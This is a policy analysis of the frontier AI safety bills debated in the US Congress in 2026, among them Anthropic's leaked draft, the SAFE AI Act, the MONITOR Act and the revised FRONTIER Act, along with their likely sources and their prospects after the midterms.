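On 16 September, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and many others wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation of models, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They named no compute threshold or penalty, but their requests were specific enough to compare with a bill.

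*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed the serious frontier AI bills on 4 December and included none from the three senators.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed that the draft set out its Advanced AI Framework, which it had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

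The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

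The numbers again resemble SB 53's, but in SB 53 they define the dangers that a company must plan for, so a fairly broad definition creates more safety work. Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act, and the word "imminent" makes the limit stricter. The Commerce Department published no evidence that would have met this test when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June.

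Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). There is a reasonable case for a high bar, because an official who can halt a product on vague grounds can also punish a company for political reasons. But requiring proof of imminent mass harm would probably block action when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually has been so far.

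### Three texts in December

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs promised "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors released a full discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The next day Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. By then Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

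| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Licensed or approved outside verifiers | Licensed outside verifiers |
| Who may block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| Automated AI research | CAISI may limit its pace and require human oversight | No direct limit | No direct limit |
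| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal standards. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards, and a developer could release a model that met them unless the Commerce Secretary stepped in. Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only bill that would create a full licensing system, in which developers would have to wait for approval before releasing a model.

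The SAFE AI Act also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a clause that appears to address cases like the Hugging Face break-in. Liability normally lets the victim recover its losses, whereas the daily civil penalty in the July version of the FRONTIER Act goes to the government.

Its most novel clause, on research, would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on development inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

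Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, had asked a month earlier in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. The SAFE AI Act partly avoids this problem because CAISI can measure computing power and limit it without defining self-improvement. But somebody must still decide how much oversight is "meaningful" when agents run thousands of experiments a day and a researcher approves a summary.

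The SAFE AI Act's timing is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other parts of the bill would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if it became law on 3 January 2027, the first day of the new Congress, those parts would not apply until July 2028. If the computing behind leading models keeps doubling every six months, the largest training runs would by then use eight times as much computing as when the bill became law.

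### Where the provisions came from

Sponsors rarely publish a list of their sources, so some of these origins rest on resemblance alone:

| Provision | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk in the June draft | SB 53 | Matching figures; Trahan's office said the state laws would be "federalized" |
| Published safety frameworks | Company practice, then SB 53 | California's legislature recorded the first step; the federal wording follows SB 53 |
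| Narrower preemption in July | Critics of the June draft | Trahan and the critics both said so |
| Licensed outside verifiers | Advocates and think tanks | Their support is on record; who first proposed the clause to the sponsors is not |
| Federal minimum that states may exceed | State officials and advocacy groups | Strong match with the September letter |
| Approval before release | White House practice in 2026 | Inferred |
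| Evaluators inside companies | Nuclear and bank supervision | Inferred |

The last two rows need the most caution. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach, but they describe a resemblance. Altman had also proposed licences to the Senate in 2023, so Schiff could have taken the idea from several places.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The obvious models are nuclear plants and large banks: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and federal examiners work inside the biggest banks. The sponsors mention neither in their November release, and may have drawn instead on a suggestion already circulating in Washington. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) called independent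 monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

One smaller bill has a documented link to a prominent warning. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The office of Rep. Whitesides says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to that statement. The bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors without human help.

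The signers wanted tools for slowing development, but the bill would provide information about it. An existing agency could collect that information, and measuring a trend offends far fewer people than stopping it. The limits in the SAFE AI Act are closer to what the signers requested, but the November release credits recent incidents and expert warnings in general, so it is only a plausible guess that this statement influenced that bill.

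### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Pending bills lapse then, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so the main obstacle of 2026 will be easier to remove. Lorica had expected Congress to consider proposals to regulate AI laboratories more seriously if Democrats won even one chamber.

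They still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. In March his administration asked Congress to displace state laws on AI development, and the December texts do the opposite. Preemption may therefore return as a condition of his signature, though some Republicans would resist it. Roy rejected it in June, and Maloy praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

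Hashim and colleagues expect many hearings and subpoenas over the chipmaker Nvidia. Both parties harshly questioned its head in early December about chips diverted to China. Such investigations could build support for AI legislation, but they could also take up committee time that a long technical bill would need.

### Text, political will or capacity first

Advocates of binding rules disagree about how to prepare for a moment like this. Those who favour drafting early argue, as Kingdon did, that a policy window closes before anyone can write a good proposal from scratch. The House record supports them as far as the bill's content goes. The June draft took usable definitions from SB 53 and gave critics something specific to correct, and their corrections turned a 269-page text into a better bill in seven weeks. Legislators therefore already had a text when the July break-in alarmed them.

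Legal text does little by itself to get a law passed. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties and detailed support from experts, but it went to a committee in July and Congress has not enacted it. Publishing text early also gives opponents something specific to attack early, as the preemption clause did.

Political will seems to decide what a draft may contain and whether it gets a vote, but hard details can still stop people who agree on the goal. Public pressure did change the bills, since the sponsors gave up first most and then all of the power to override stronger state laws. Some think will must therefore come first, because legislators can always find drafters once they want a law. The September talks count against this view. Thune, who controlled the Senate's schedule, and Cruz, who controlled the relevant committee, both wanted a bill on catastrophic risk, but they could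 not agree in time on who would run the tests, so they published no text that month.

A third group wants governments to build capacity now and leave most of the detailed rules until later, because the technology may soon look different. Under this approach, sometimes called radical optionality, the government would hire technical staff, develop tests, secure access to information and prepare emergency powers so that it could respond to whichever dangers appear. Leicht made a related case after the veto of SB 1047, when he urged advocates to build testing institutes first.

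The lack of reliable tests favours this group. It is the main reason for licensing private verifiers in the Washington Examiner article, and it probably explains some of the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, proposed a federal testing programme partly so that Congress could base later regulation on its results. If the bill had passed, Congress might have had some of those results when drafting the 2026 bills.

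Government capacity to test AI has limits without legal duties, though. CAISI tests models only when developers agree, and it gave officials no power to inspect OpenAI's internal systems before the July break-in. Waiting for better science also assumes that Congress will still be willing to act later. The SAFE AI Act combines the two approaches, with an emergency power that starts almost at once and standards that follow. Congress could shorten the gap between them by funding evaluators and test development in 2027, before it agrees on the rest of the bill.
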